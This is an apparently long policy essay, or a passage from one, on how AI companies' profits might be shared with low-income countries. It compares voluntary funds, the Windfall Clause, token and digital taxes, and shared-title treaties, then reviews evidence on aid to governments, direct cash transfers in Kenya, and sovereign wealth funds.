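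The word "should" explains much of this. A company that pays takes on a cost that its competitors avoid, and one that doesn't pay keeps its access to the data, which are mostly in public databases. The fund is young, but older funds with voluntary income have also fallen short. The UN's Loss and Damage fund for climate disasters aimed for $100 billion a year by 2030 and had about $591 million in total when Devex compared the funds. The Adaptation Fund came closer to its target, with about $135 million in new pledges toward $300 million.

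The Cali formula would raise a lot of money from AI if companies had to follow it. One percent of NVIDIA's profit, at its latest quarterly rate, is $2.6 billion a year, nearly the whole UN target. But the formula also lets companies choose to pay 0.1% of revenue instead, which for NVIDIA is only $0.46 billion. Any company whose profit is more than 10% of its revenue would pay less this way, so an AI levy should not leave the choice to the company.

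### Company pledges

AI companies have long made general promises to share their gains. Dennis and colleagues note that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, a company would make a legally binding commitment now to donate a rising share of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Signing now costs little because nobody knows which company will earn a windfall, or whether any will. Once the profits exist, their owners will have far more reason to refuse.

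The proposal's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. The brackets are set as shares of world output, here taken as $125 trillion a year. The last column applies the schedule to a company that earns $500 billion.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Company earning $500 billion pays |
|---|---|---|---|
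| Up to 0.1% | First $125 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $125 billion to $1.25 trillion | 1% | $3.75 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.25 trillion to $12.5 trillion | 20% | Nothing |
| Above 10% | Over $12.5 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

About 700 million people live in low-income countries, so $3.75 billion comes to a little over $5 per person per year if all of it goes to them. That is less than the roughly $7 that Uganda is to get under its health agreement with the United States. The company would give up 0.75% of its profit.

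The sums are much larger in the next bracket. A company with profits of $2.5 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe about $261 billion, more than $370 for each person in a low-income country. No company has come near such a profit. The clause is best understood as insurance against an extreme concentration of wealth, and a designer who needs money in 2028 should not count on it. Lower thresholds would raise more money sooner, but they would remove the main reason signing is easy.

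No leading AI company signed in the years after the proposal appeared. Even if one did, the windfall might go to a competitor that hadn't, or the company might move its most profitable assets into a new entity outside the agreement. Recipients also have weak legal standing unless the contract names them. If a company promises to pay a foundation, the foundation can sue for the money, but a recipient country such as Malawi can't.

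OpenAI has shown how an early promise can change before it pays out. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company's shares instead. The shares were worth over $100 billion, so the nonprofit may well have gained from the exchange. But they replaced its claim on an extreme windfall, and no government outside the United States had any part in the decision.

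### Taxes

A country that hosts AI companies can tax their profits and give part of the revenue away. This could probably raise more than any other source here, and companies can't opt out of a tax as they can from a pledge. But the recipient's share would still be a gift, because legislators decide on foreign aid in each budget and may cut it, even in rich countries with a long record of giving. In February 2025, Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

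The alternative is for the user's country to collect the tax. *Position* proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Providers usually measure use in tokens. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills a customer in Argentina $1 would owe Argentina 10 cents. Moving the data centre or the company's profits to a low-tax country would not change the amount owed, because the tax depends on where the customer is. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt, which would spare local start-ups.

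A low-income country would raise little from this tax at first. If 1% of a population of 50 million pay $20 a month for an AI model, they spend $120 million a year, and a 10% tax brings in $12 million, or 24 cents per inhabitant. Free accounts would bring in nothing, and the proposal exempts businesses that buy AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. But the revenue should grow with use, and no foreign parliament has to approve it.

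Collecting the tax is harder than calculating it. Under the proposal, the company that runs the data centre would verify the number of tokens and report the tax due. If it could not verify the number, it would apply a standard charge for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's internal workings. According to *Position*, researchers have not yet made the first two methods reliable, so enforcement would currently require audits. A small country is unlikely to get such access to an American company's model. It would also collect nothing from firms that run open-weight models on their own machines.

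Providers might pass the tax on to users, and some people who can barely afford AI would then stop paying for it. Under a single rate, speakers of languages that are rare in the training data would also pay more tax for the same service, because the same sentence often takes more tokens in those languages. *Position* suggests separate rates for different languages.

Kenya and South Africa already have a simpler version, a value added tax on digital services that foreign companies sell to their residents, which the supplier registers for and pays. Extending it to AI subscriptions requires only the supplier's sales figures, not token counts. It also does not single out AI companies, which matters because the United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs over taxes aimed at its technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade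 talks over it. *Position* recommends that countries introduce token taxes in regional groups, because a group is harder to punish than a single state.

The UN tax talks cover taxes on the providers' income, as opposed to their sales. Most existing tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office. An AI provider can serve millions of customers without one. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to negotiate a framework convention on tax and a protocol on income from cross-border services in the digital economy. The nine opponents included the United States, Britain and Japan.

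The United States walked out of the UN tax talks in February 2025. The other countries are still negotiating and are due to send final texts to the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Ratification would take longer, and the agreement would not bind the United States, where most of the leading AI companies pay tax, unless it joined. A poor country that wants revenue before 2030 would therefore do better to start with taxes on sales, which income tax treaties generally don't restrict.

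### Shared title

States can also agree that something belongs to everyone, so that whoever exploits it owes the rest a share. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did this for seabed minerals beyond national waters, declaring them "the common heritage of mankind". An International Seabed Authority would license mining, distribute part of the revenue, and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market.

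Developing countries had pressed for this regime over the resistance of rich ones. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. By November 1993 it had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, nearly all of them from developing countries. It was about to become law without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine the seabed.

A second agreement in July 1994 rewrote the mining rules to bring those states in. It dropped the compulsory transfer of technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy what they needed on the open market or get it through joint ventures. It also ended states' duty to finance the Enterprise and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany joined the convention that year, and France, Japan and Britain had joined by 1997. The United States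 never ratified it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, bypassing the Authority, which at that point had no mining revenue to share.

The convention also contains a smaller right that rich states accepted from the start. A coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore owes other members a share of the value. The share is zero for the first five years, 1% in the sixth, and rises by a point a year to 7%. Coastal states agreed to pay because they wanted their claim to that outer shelf recognised, and the same convention recognised it.

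Common heritage would be harder to apply to AI than to the seabed, because nobody owned the seabed minerals in 1982, whereas every large model and data centre already has an owner. The best candidate for shared ownership is training data, since much of it is writing and knowledge that people all over the world produced. A treaty could require developers to pay for using it. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Although he was speaking about security risks, the White House would presumably also oppose a treaty that gave other countries a claim on American companies' income.

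### Do recipients accept a right more readily than a gift?

The table compares the sources. The sums come from the examples above, so they show orders of magnitude and are not forecasts.

| Source | Possible size | Reliability so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary fund | $3 billion in total (UN target for AI) | From $1,000 for the Cali Fund to over $65 billion for the Global Fund | Gift |
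| Windfall Clause | $3.75 billion a year from a company earning $500 billion | No payments | Contract, usually with someone other than the recipient |
| Tax in the company's home country | $2.6 billion a year from 1% of NVIDIA's profit | Good for collection, poor for passing the money on | Gift |
| Tax in the user's country | $12 million a year for a country of 50 million | Untried for tokens, routine for value added tax | Right |
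| Shared title | Unknown | No seabed mining revenue by 2025 | Right |

Recipients seem to care about their standing. India refused disaster relief in 2004 but took loans. Developing countries ratified the law of the sea a decade before most rich ones. Although the Cali Fund is nearly empty, more than 70 developing countries asked in August 2026 for members of the Convention on Biological Diversity to review the documents that govern it, according to Ramakrishnan (2026). A guide from the convention describes the fund as "not a traditional donor or aid fund".

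This evidence doesn't prove that a gift would have failed where a right succeeded, because governments rarely get to choose between the two on equal terms. When the need is great, they accept gifts with hard conditions, as most of the 36 governments that signed American health agreements did. Ratifying a treaty that might pay out one day also requires little of a government, so the early ratifications are weak evidence of what it would give up for a right. A right to tax can also meet resistance, because the country's own citizens may bear the tax. In June 2024, Kenya's president withdrew a finance bill after deadly protests against new taxes.

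The evidence that givers avoid granting rights is stronger. The United States stayed out of the seabed regime even after the 1994 concessions, and it left the tax talks before they produced a text. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources a common heritage, and no state that has landed people or robots on the Moon under its own programme has ratified it. Members of the biodiversity convention could agree on the Cali Fund partly because it does not require companies to pay.

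Givers agree to pay when recipients control something they need. After Indonesia withheld its flu viruses, WHO members agreed in 2011 that manufacturers using the organization's virus-sharing network would pay about half of the network's running costs. This has raised roughly $28 million a year, from much the same industries that have given the Cali Fund almost nothing. Vaccine makers pay because they need the network for timely samples, whereas anyone can download the genetic sequences that the Cali Fund covers without paying.

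Poorer countries have a few comparable assets in AI, such as health records, recordings of local languages, minerals and their own markets. They could charge AI companies for access to any of these by contract, without a treaty or a donor. The charge has to stay below what the company would lose by going elsewhere. In the example of the country with 50 million people, subscriptions bring in $120 million a year, so a company that earns $500 billion could leave that market with little effect on its earnings.

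## Paying cash to governments or directly to people

Money raised by a tax, a pledge or a contract can go to a government, which spends it through its budget, or directly to citizens. Economists have disagreed for decades about how much payments to governments help. The evidence on payments to people is better because of several large trials in Kenya. But a charity funded those trials, which covered only a few rural counties, and a national programme would need the state's consent.

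### Four views of aid to governments

Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised the UN, argued in *The End of Poverty* (2005) that the poorest countries are too poor to make the investments they need to grow. Families that spend nearly everything they earn on basic needs cannot save, and their government cannot tax them enough to build roads and clinics. He proposed a large burst of aid to raise investment until local savings and taxes could sustain it, after which the aid could end. If Sachs is right, a small yearly transfer may achieve little, because investment would never reach that level. Sachs tested the idea in the Millennium Villages, where African communities received a package of farming, health and school programmes. Independent evaluators in northern Ghana found that the package had not reduced poverty there.

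William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, replied in *The White Man's Burden* (2006) that rich countries had already spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades and achieved little. He blamed a lack of feedback. Villagers can't vote out a foreign aid agency that serves them badly, or take their business elsewhere as a shop's customers can. Easterly preferred small programmes that could be tested, and dropped if they failed.

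Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian-born economist, went further in *Dead Aid* (2009), arguing that aid paid to African governments, as distinct from charity and emergency relief, feeds corruption and gives politicians money to fight over. She wanted donors to phase it out within about five years and governments to borrow on the bond markets instead. Many did borrow, but lenders did no better than donors at keeping public finances sound in Zambia, which defaulted in 2020, or in Ghana, which defaulted in 2022.

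Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, argued in *The Great Escape* (2013) that a government funded by foreign money can neglect its citizens because it doesn't have to bargain with them for taxes. Studies disagree about whether aid reduces tax collection, and there are counterexamples to Deaton's argument. British grants covered about half of Botswana's budget at independence in 1966, and the country went on to become one of the best-governed in Africa. Still, AI could make Deaton's worry more serious, because a government that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work would have few reasons to listen to them. Klinova points out that people whose labour matters less may also lose political power, and that redistribution would need mechanisms to protect that power.

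Sachs thinks poor countries mainly lack money, while the other three think they mainly lack governments or agencies that answer to the people they serve. Someone designing a transfer who agrees with Sachs would pay a large sum early, while someone who agrees with Deaton would keep the transfer small relative to the government's own revenue, or pay citizens directly.

### What the growth estimates can bear

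A simple comparison of countries can't show whether aid makes economies grow. Donors send more money to countries in trouble, which makes aid look harmful, but they also reward countries that are doing well, which makes it look useful. A war or a drought can change both aid and growth at once, and the figures for aid are inaccurate.

Economists try to get round this with an instrument, something that changes how much aid a country gets but affects its growth in no other way. Rajan and Subramanian (2005), in *Aid and Growth*, found that in three of the four periods they examined, countries with more aid grew more slowly, by about 0.1 percentage points a year for each extra 1% of GDP in aid. Because this correlation doesn't establish cause, they then predicted each country's aid from the donors' non-economic motives, such as old colonial ties, and tested whether countries with more predicted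 aid grew faster. They found no robust effect, positive or negative. This held whether or not the recipient had good policies, and for different types of aid and lengths of period.

This null result is weaker than it sounds. Rajan and Subramanian note that even the benefit theory predicts may be too small to detect in such noisy data. Their instrument is also open to doubt, because a colonial past can affect a country's growth through its institutions, regardless of aid.

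*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) uses a better instrument, which comes from the World Bank's rules. Since 1987 the International Development Association, the part of the Bank that gives grants and cheap loans, has used an income threshold to help decide which countries qualify. The threshold began at $580 per person and has since changed only with inflation. Nothing special happens to an economy at that income, but other donors also cut back once a country passes it, and aid as a share of national income falls by about 59% on average. Thirty-five countries crossed the threshold from below between 1987 and 2010, at different times. The paper compares their growth before and after crossing, and estimates that an extra 1% of national income in aid raises yearly growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points.

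In a country with an average income of $1,000, aid worth 1% of income is $10 per person a year. After three years of this aid, average income would be about $10 a year higher than without it. That would be a good return if the gain lasted, but the method only detects effects over a few years.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. All 35 countries had grown enough to cross the line, so they may have used aid better than countries that remained below it. The estimate is also based on cuts in aid, and a sudden cut may do more harm than a similar increase does good. Some countries could have crossed after a few lucky years and then slowed down even without losing aid, although the result held when Galiani and colleagues controlled for earlier growth. In 2015, Axel Dreher and Steffen Lohmann used the same threshold to study regions within countries, measuring growth by the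 brightness of lights at night, and found no effect of aid.

These estimates combine famine relief, roads, consultants' fees and payments to political allies, so none of them isolates the effect of cash paid into a government's budget. They give someone designing a sharing scheme little reason to promise fast growth, and they don't support Moyo's claim that aid generally makes countries poorer.

### What happens to money in the treasury

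Some aid money leaves the country that receives it. The economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers matched World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with quarterly data on foreign bank deposits. When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by about 3.4%, while their deposits in other financial centres did not rise. This implies that about 7.5% of the aid leaked to havens, and the rate was higher in the countries most dependent on aid. The data don't identify the account holders, who could be officials, contractors or well-connected businesspeople. They also leave out stolen money that was spent on houses or kept in the country.

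Fungibility, where a government responds to aid by moving its own money elsewhere, is harder to detect than theft. If a donor gives $50 million for schools and the education ministry cuts its own contribution by $30 million, the schools gain only $20 million, yet an auditor could trace every donated dollar to a classroom. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2010 that for each dollar of health aid, recipient governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. A later reanalysis found that the effect largely disappeared without a few extreme values, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Budget support avoids the pretence that aid adds only to a chosen service, because it isn't earmarked. The donor has to judge the whole budget, and should not contribute if it objects to the government's other spending.

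A large inflow can also hurt exporters, an effect economists call Dutch disease. The government receives dollars but pays nurses and builders in local currency. If the central bank sells the dollars for local currency, that currency strengthens. If it keeps the dollars and creates new money, domestic prices and wages tend to rise instead.

If a Kenyan farm sells a box of roses abroad for $10 at 130 shillings to the dollar, it receives 1,300 shillings. It pays 1,100 in wages and other local costs and keeps 200. If the shilling strengthens to 117 per dollar, the same box brings in 1,170 shillings and the profit falls to 70. The 10% change in the exchange rate removes 65% of the profit, and a small rise in wages would remove the rest. The farm may close, and the jobs may not come back when the transfer ends. *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth* (2011) found that exporting industries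 grew more slowly relative to others in countries that received more aid.

The effects depend heavily on how the government spends the money. Dollars that pay for imported medicines or computer chips go straight back abroad and barely affect the exchange rate. A government can also save part of the money abroad, or spend it on ports and power lines that cut exporters' costs.

The size of a transfer also matters. A transfer of $5 or $10 per person is unlikely to disturb most economies. But under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits of 2% of world output would owe more than $370 for each person in a low-income country. The World Bank's upper limit for that category was $1,145 of income per person in 2023, so the payment would be at least about a third of average income. Few governments have had to absorb so much money so quickly, and most of those that have were oil exporters.

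### Budget support and its interruptions

A group of donors and recipient governments commissioned an evaluation of budget support in Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mozambique, Nicaragua, Rwanda, Uganda and Vietnam from 1994 to 2004. The evaluators found that budget support usually helped governments spend more on basic services and manage their finances better. They found no clear evidence that corruption affected it more than other aid, and could not establish whether it had reduced income poverty. Later evaluations in countries including Mali, Tanzania and Zambia had similar results. More children went to school, but the quality of teaching lagged.

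The worst failures of budget support came when donors stopped paying. After donors suspended budget support to Malawi in 2001, the government borrowed at home at high interest rates to keep paying its bills. In 2016 Mozambique admitted that it had hidden more than $1 billion of state-backed loans, and its donors suspended their payments. The donors had a good reason, but the suspension also hurt people who depended on public services and had not taken out the loans. Cutting budget support affects more of the government than closing a project does, because it reduces the money for salaries and medicines across the whole budget.

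One sign of trouble that appears long before an audit is a gap between what the treasury releases and what schools and clinics receive. Researchers who surveyed Ugandan primary schools in the mid-1990s found that only 13% of a government grant for running costs had reached the schools between 1991 and 1995. The government then began publishing the transfers in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were getting more than 80%. Other reforms happened in the same years, so publication may not explain the whole increase. Phoning 100 randomly chosen schools each term is cheap and would have revealed the problem years earlier.

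A giver should also watch whether the government's own spending on health and education falls as the transfer arrives, and whether exporters outside mining and oil lose orders while the exchange rate rises. Another warning sign is state companies borrowing without publishing the terms, as they did in Mozambique. The giver should check that its own payments arrive on time. If they are months late, a finance ministry will start to treat them as a bonus and stop relying on them to hire teachers.

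### Cash in Kenyan villages

Direct payments bypass the treasury, and researchers can test them far more rigorously than payments to governments because they can randomly choose which villages get the money. The best-known trials studied GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone. Dennis and colleagues give it as an example of an organisation that could deliver AI companies' profits to individuals.

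*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 villages in Siaya County, a poor farming area in western Kenya. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households there, in three instalments over eight months. The researchers picked villages at random, and every household in them with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, got the money. They also varied how many villages in each neighbourhood took part, to measure the effects on people who lived near recipients but received no money themselves.

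About 18 months after the payments began, recipients were spending roughly 13% more than similar households elsewhere, and so were neighbours who had received nothing. Most of the neighbours' gain came from wages, since local shops and mills were selling more and paying their workers more. The neighbours had not borrowed, sold their belongings or received gifts from recipients.

Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, although the cash came to more than 15% of local output at its peak and economists had worried that so much would push prices up. Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, so the owner could serve several more without hiring anyone or buying new equipment.

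Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred added about $2.50 to the local economy. Advocates of cash often cite this figure, but it is imprecise. The standard error is about 1.4, and a test of whether the true value exceeds $1 is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.14).

A national programme might also have different effects. The payments were less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, too little to affect the exchange rate, and donors abroad funded them, so they did not raise Kenyans' taxes. Spare capacity would run out sooner if every village received money at once. In the Philippines, a government cash programme raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5% to 7%, and researchers found more stunted growth among young children whose families did not qualify.

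### Monthly income or a lump sum

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes a second Kenyan trial, which compared three ways of paying every adult in a village. The results were measured after about two years, when adults in all three groups had received roughly the same amount.

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | Non-farm businesses after about two years |
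|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term income | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years | 25% more of them, with nearly double the net revenue |
| Short-term income | 80 | The same, for two years | Noticeably less growth than in the other two groups |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments | Growth similar to the long-term group, or larger |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing | No payment |

The two monthly groups had received the same amount of cash, so the difference between them came from the promise of ten more years of payments. Opening a shop takes a large sum at the start, and saving for one makes more sense if money will keep coming in to stock it. Long-term recipients joined savings clubs in far greater numbers than the others. Members of these clubs regularly pay in small amounts and take turns collecting the whole pot.

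When AI gains are shared through long-term payments, part of the payments' value depends on whether people believe they will continue. A company or parliament that can stop paying next year is in effect offering short-term payments, even if it announces long-term ones. If it can't make a binding promise, a lump sum would probably do more for local business.

In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the differences in business growth between recipients of a lump sum and recipients of a 12-year income were not statistically significant, although OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), a public radio report, said that lump-sum recipients did best. The lump sum also improved mental health less than the 12-year income did. People with a monthly income knew that more money was coming if a business failed. Total working hours stayed the same under the guaranteed income,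 as adults left paid farm work for businesses of their own.

Two GiveDirectly directors co-wrote the basic income paper, and one of them, Paul Niehaus, also worked on the Siaya study. The researchers in both trials registered their main outcomes in advance, which made it harder to pick flattering results. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist at Georgetown University who was not involved, told OPB that the basic income trial was "well-executed".

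Little is known about what happens after a decade. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early, unpublished results from Siaya, where recipients were still spending about 12% more up to seven years later. In Uganda, another programme gave young people about $375 each to start a trade. Their earnings advantage had largely faded after nine years, then reappeared among men during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when those with a trade kept more of their income.

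### Fewer infant deaths

Researchers returned to Siaya in 2023 and recorded more than 100,000 births. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) found that in recipient households the payments cut deaths before age one by 48%, from about 40 to 21 per 1,000 births, and deaths before age five by 45%.

The benefit depended almost entirely on timing. Households that were receiving money in the month of a birth had about 40 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births. Infant deaths hardly fell when the money arrived before the pregnancy, presumably because families had already spent it. Once the payments ended, infant mortality returned to the level in villages that had received no money.

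With the money, women worked 24 hours a week less in late pregnancy and the first months after birth, about half the usual amount, and more of them gave birth in a hospital. Deaths among babies also fell in places far from any hospital, so rest and better food probably helped too. Earlier childbearing, which the cash may have encouraged in some families, can't explain the fall, because deaths fell among babies whose mothers were already pregnant when they learned of the money.

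Nearly all of the reduction occurred in the poorer half of households, which also gained least in later spending and assets. An evaluator who looked only at income would have concluded that the money did little for these households.

Cash is still an expensive way to save lives if it goes to everyone. GiveDirectly accepts that its programmes will always cost more per life saved than the health programmes it compares them with. Walker and colleagues calculate that payments limited to women in the last three months of pregnancy could come close to several standard maternal and child health programmes in cost per life saved. GiveDirectly is now piloting payments to pregnant women in rural Kenya. A government could run such a scheme through its clinics, where staff can confirm a pregnancy far more cheaply than they can measure a family's wealth.

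Extending the payments in the Kenyan trials to all low-income countries would be expensive. Under the Windfall Clause, a company earning $500 billion would owe $3.75 billion, enough to pay $1,000 each to 3.75 million households a year, before delivery costs. That is about 2% of the households in low-income countries, so reaching all of them once would take more than 40 years. A basic income of $0.75 a day for every adult in those countries would cost about $96 billion a year.

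### Reaching everyone

Kenya is an unusually easy place to pay people. About 96% of Kenyan households had a mobile money account by 2014, and mobile money works on a basic phone without internet access. Recipients in Siaya needed an account with M-Pesa, the main provider, and those without a phone could buy one out of their first payment. The same programme would cost more and reach fewer people in a country with fewer phones or cash agents.

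Verifying identity is often the harder problem, because a payer has to know that each person exists and collects only once. According to the World Bank, around 800 million people have no official identification, which phone companies usually ask for before they register a SIM card.

The effects of biometric checks depend on the rules around them, as in two Indian states. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric payment cards reduced theft from public programmes without shutting people out, partly because officials could still pay those who had no card. Jharkhand required a biometric check for food rations. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that households that had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits, while the check did not reduce theft. Any payment system for AI gains needs a manual fallback, even though this will allow some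 fraud.

In 2020, Togo's government built a system called Novissi within weeks to send people money during the pandemic. Applicants registered by phone with their voter card number, and those who qualified often received the money within minutes. GiveDirectly later paid for an extension to poorer rural areas, where researchers used satellite images and phone records to estimate who was poorest. This method missed fewer poor people than choosing whole districts would have, but more than a complete household register would have. It also could not reach anyone without a SIM card.

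In 2015, almost half of the eligible households in Kenya's Homa Bay County refused cash from GiveDirectly. Many doubted that a stranger would give away so much for nothing, and rumours linked the cash to cults. People could easily be as suspicious of an unexplained payment from a foreign AI company.

Direct payments can also be stolen. GiveDirectly disclosed in 2023 that its staff and others had stolen about $900,000 from poor families in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Employees there had helped register recipients' SIM cards, which allowed them to take control of the cards.

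### Why states object, and how to include them

A minister who agrees to direct payments to households gives up control of the money and much of the credit for it. Governments also have better reasons to object. Households can't buy a power line or a court system, however much cash they have, and a parliament may reasonably want to decide how to split a national windfall between households and public spending. The central bank also needs to know when large sums will arrive.

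Data can be as contentious as money. A foreign payer needs names, phone numbers and some measure of poverty for millions of people. Ghana and Zambia fought to keep this kind of record out of their health agreements with the United States. In 2019 the World Food Programme wanted to use a biometric register in Yemen to curb theft of food aid, but the Houthi authorities resisted because they objected to foreign control of the data. The agency suspended part of its deliveries for about two months until the authorities agreed to the register.

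One way to include the state is to let it run the programme while others pay. Ethiopia has done this since 2005 with a safety net that gives several million people food or cash, mostly in return for public work. Foreign donors cover much of the cost, while the government keeps the register and gets the credit. This arrangement risks favouritism. Human Rights Watch reported in 2010 that Ethiopian officials had denied aid to opposition supporters. Novissi could be a model for a middle course, in which the state owns the system and an outside funder pays only for people who meet a published rule.

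Another approach is to pay citizens directly and let the treasury tax back part of the money. Todd Moss and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, proposed this for oil revenue. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, though it has no state income tax to recover part of it. The government would still get money for roads and clinics, but it would have to take it visibly from people who had just received it. This answers Deaton's objection better than budget support does, though a finance minister may object that the state could get the same money in one transaction instead of two.

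A simpler compromise is to split the transfer between the government's budget and its citizens by a published formula. This gives the treasury a reason to let the direct payments continue, and citizens who receive their share a reason to ask how the government spent its own.

The organisation that makes the payments can see most problems within the first few months, if it looks for these signs:

- Many enrolled people have not withdrawn any money after a month, which may mean that they live too far from an agent or that someone else controls the account.
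- The list contains far fewer women, old people or disabled people than the census would predict.
- Several recipients share one phone number, or the same employee registered an unusual number of SIM cards.
- Food prices rise in remote markets, where traders can't quickly bring in more supplies.
- Whole villages decline to enrol.
- Local officials or agents start to charge people for a place on the list.
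- Enrolment jumps just before an election, or only in districts that support the government.

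## Giving capital and making it last

Yearly payments stop when a giver loses interest or runs short of money. With an endowment, the giver hands over capital once and the country spends the returns. The main danger then is that whoever controls the fund will spend the capital too. A government under pressure can spend several generations' savings in a few years. Countries with oil, gas and minerals have faced this temptation for decades, and many save resource revenue in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests public savings.

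### How much a fund can spend

A fund can last indefinitely if it spends no more than its real return, which is what it earns after inflation and fees. Suppose a country has a $1 billion endowment that earns 5% a year after fees, while prices rise by 2%. It can spend about 3%, or $30 million. The other $20 million stays in the fund, which starts the next year at $1.02 billion and can buy as much as before. If the government instead spends $80 million a year and raises that sum with inflation, the fund runs out after about 16 years.

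Nobody knows next year's return, so funds usually spend the expected real return, a cautious estimate of the long-run average. Many also smooth their payments. If a fund's value drops from $1 billion to $750 million, a plain 3% rule cuts the payment from $30 million to $22.5 million at once. If the rule applies to the average value over five years, the payment first falls only to $28.5 million, and markets may recover before it falls further.

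The rule preserves the purchasing power of the whole fund, but each person's share shrinks if the population grows. In many low-income countries, the population grows by about 2.5% a year. With a 3% real return, such a country could spend only 0.5% of the fund each year, or $5 million in this example, to keep the payment per person constant.

Endowments therefore need a lot of capital to produce a modest income. Under a 3% rule, the $3 billion that the UN wants for its AI fund would yield $90 million a year, or about $1 million for each of the 92 vulnerable countries.

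Paul Collier, Anthony Venables and two other economists argued in 2010 that a poor country short of roads and electricity should invest more of a windfall at home early on instead of saving most of it, because good domestic projects can earn more than foreign shares. Their advice depends on the government choosing good projects, which governments with sudden wealth often fail to do.

### Norway and Alaska

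Norway created its oil fund in 1990. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect, a British magazine. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to spend the fund's expected real return, which they estimated at 4% at first and 3% since 2017. They can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. The fund invests only abroad, which limits Dutch disease and stops ministers from using it to favour companies at home.

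The guideline isn't a law, and a majority in parliament could ignore it in any budget. It has lasted because most parties support it. Norway also had an effective tax system and civil service before it found oil, so its governments never depended on the fund for most of their spending.

Alaska gave its Permanent Fund stronger legal protection. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund, and legislators may spend the earnings but not the principal. The fund is now worth $91 billion (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, which gave voters a reason to watch over the fund. When the state asked them in 1999 whether it could spend some of the earnings on government, 83% said no.

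The dividend itself has been less secure. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators did not have to follow the old formula. The dividend has depended on a yearly political fight since. It peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* contrasts Alaska with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects their payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up.

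Alaska's permanent dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people employed, which may reassure a finance minister who worries that such a payment would discourage work. Part-time work did rise by 1.8 percentage points. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found this by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had moved similarly before 1982. They suggest that some people did work less, but that dividend spending created jobs in shops and services. These results come from payments of one or two thousand dollars in a rich state, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a dividend worth a third of average income.

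### Three funds that came under pressure

Timor-Leste, which became independent in 2002, copied much of Norway's model. IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a disclosure for an international association of sovereign wealth funds, gives the spending limit as 3% of the country's petroleum wealth. That wealth is the fund's value plus the present value of expected oil and gas income. IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste* (2025) puts the fund at 939% of the non-oil economy in 2024, or about $18.3 billion. Because production has ended, the limit is now close to 3% of the fund's value, about $550 million a year.

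In 2025 the government withdrew $1.45 billion, according to the Central Bank of Timor-Leste (2026). That is about 8% of the fund, the same rate that emptied the imaginary endowment in 16 years. The fund held its value that year because its investments returned 10.4%, but their average return since the fund began is 4.67% before inflation. The IMF expects the money to run out by the end of the 2030s if large withdrawals continue. The World Bank forecasts an earlier date, 2035, according to Macao News.

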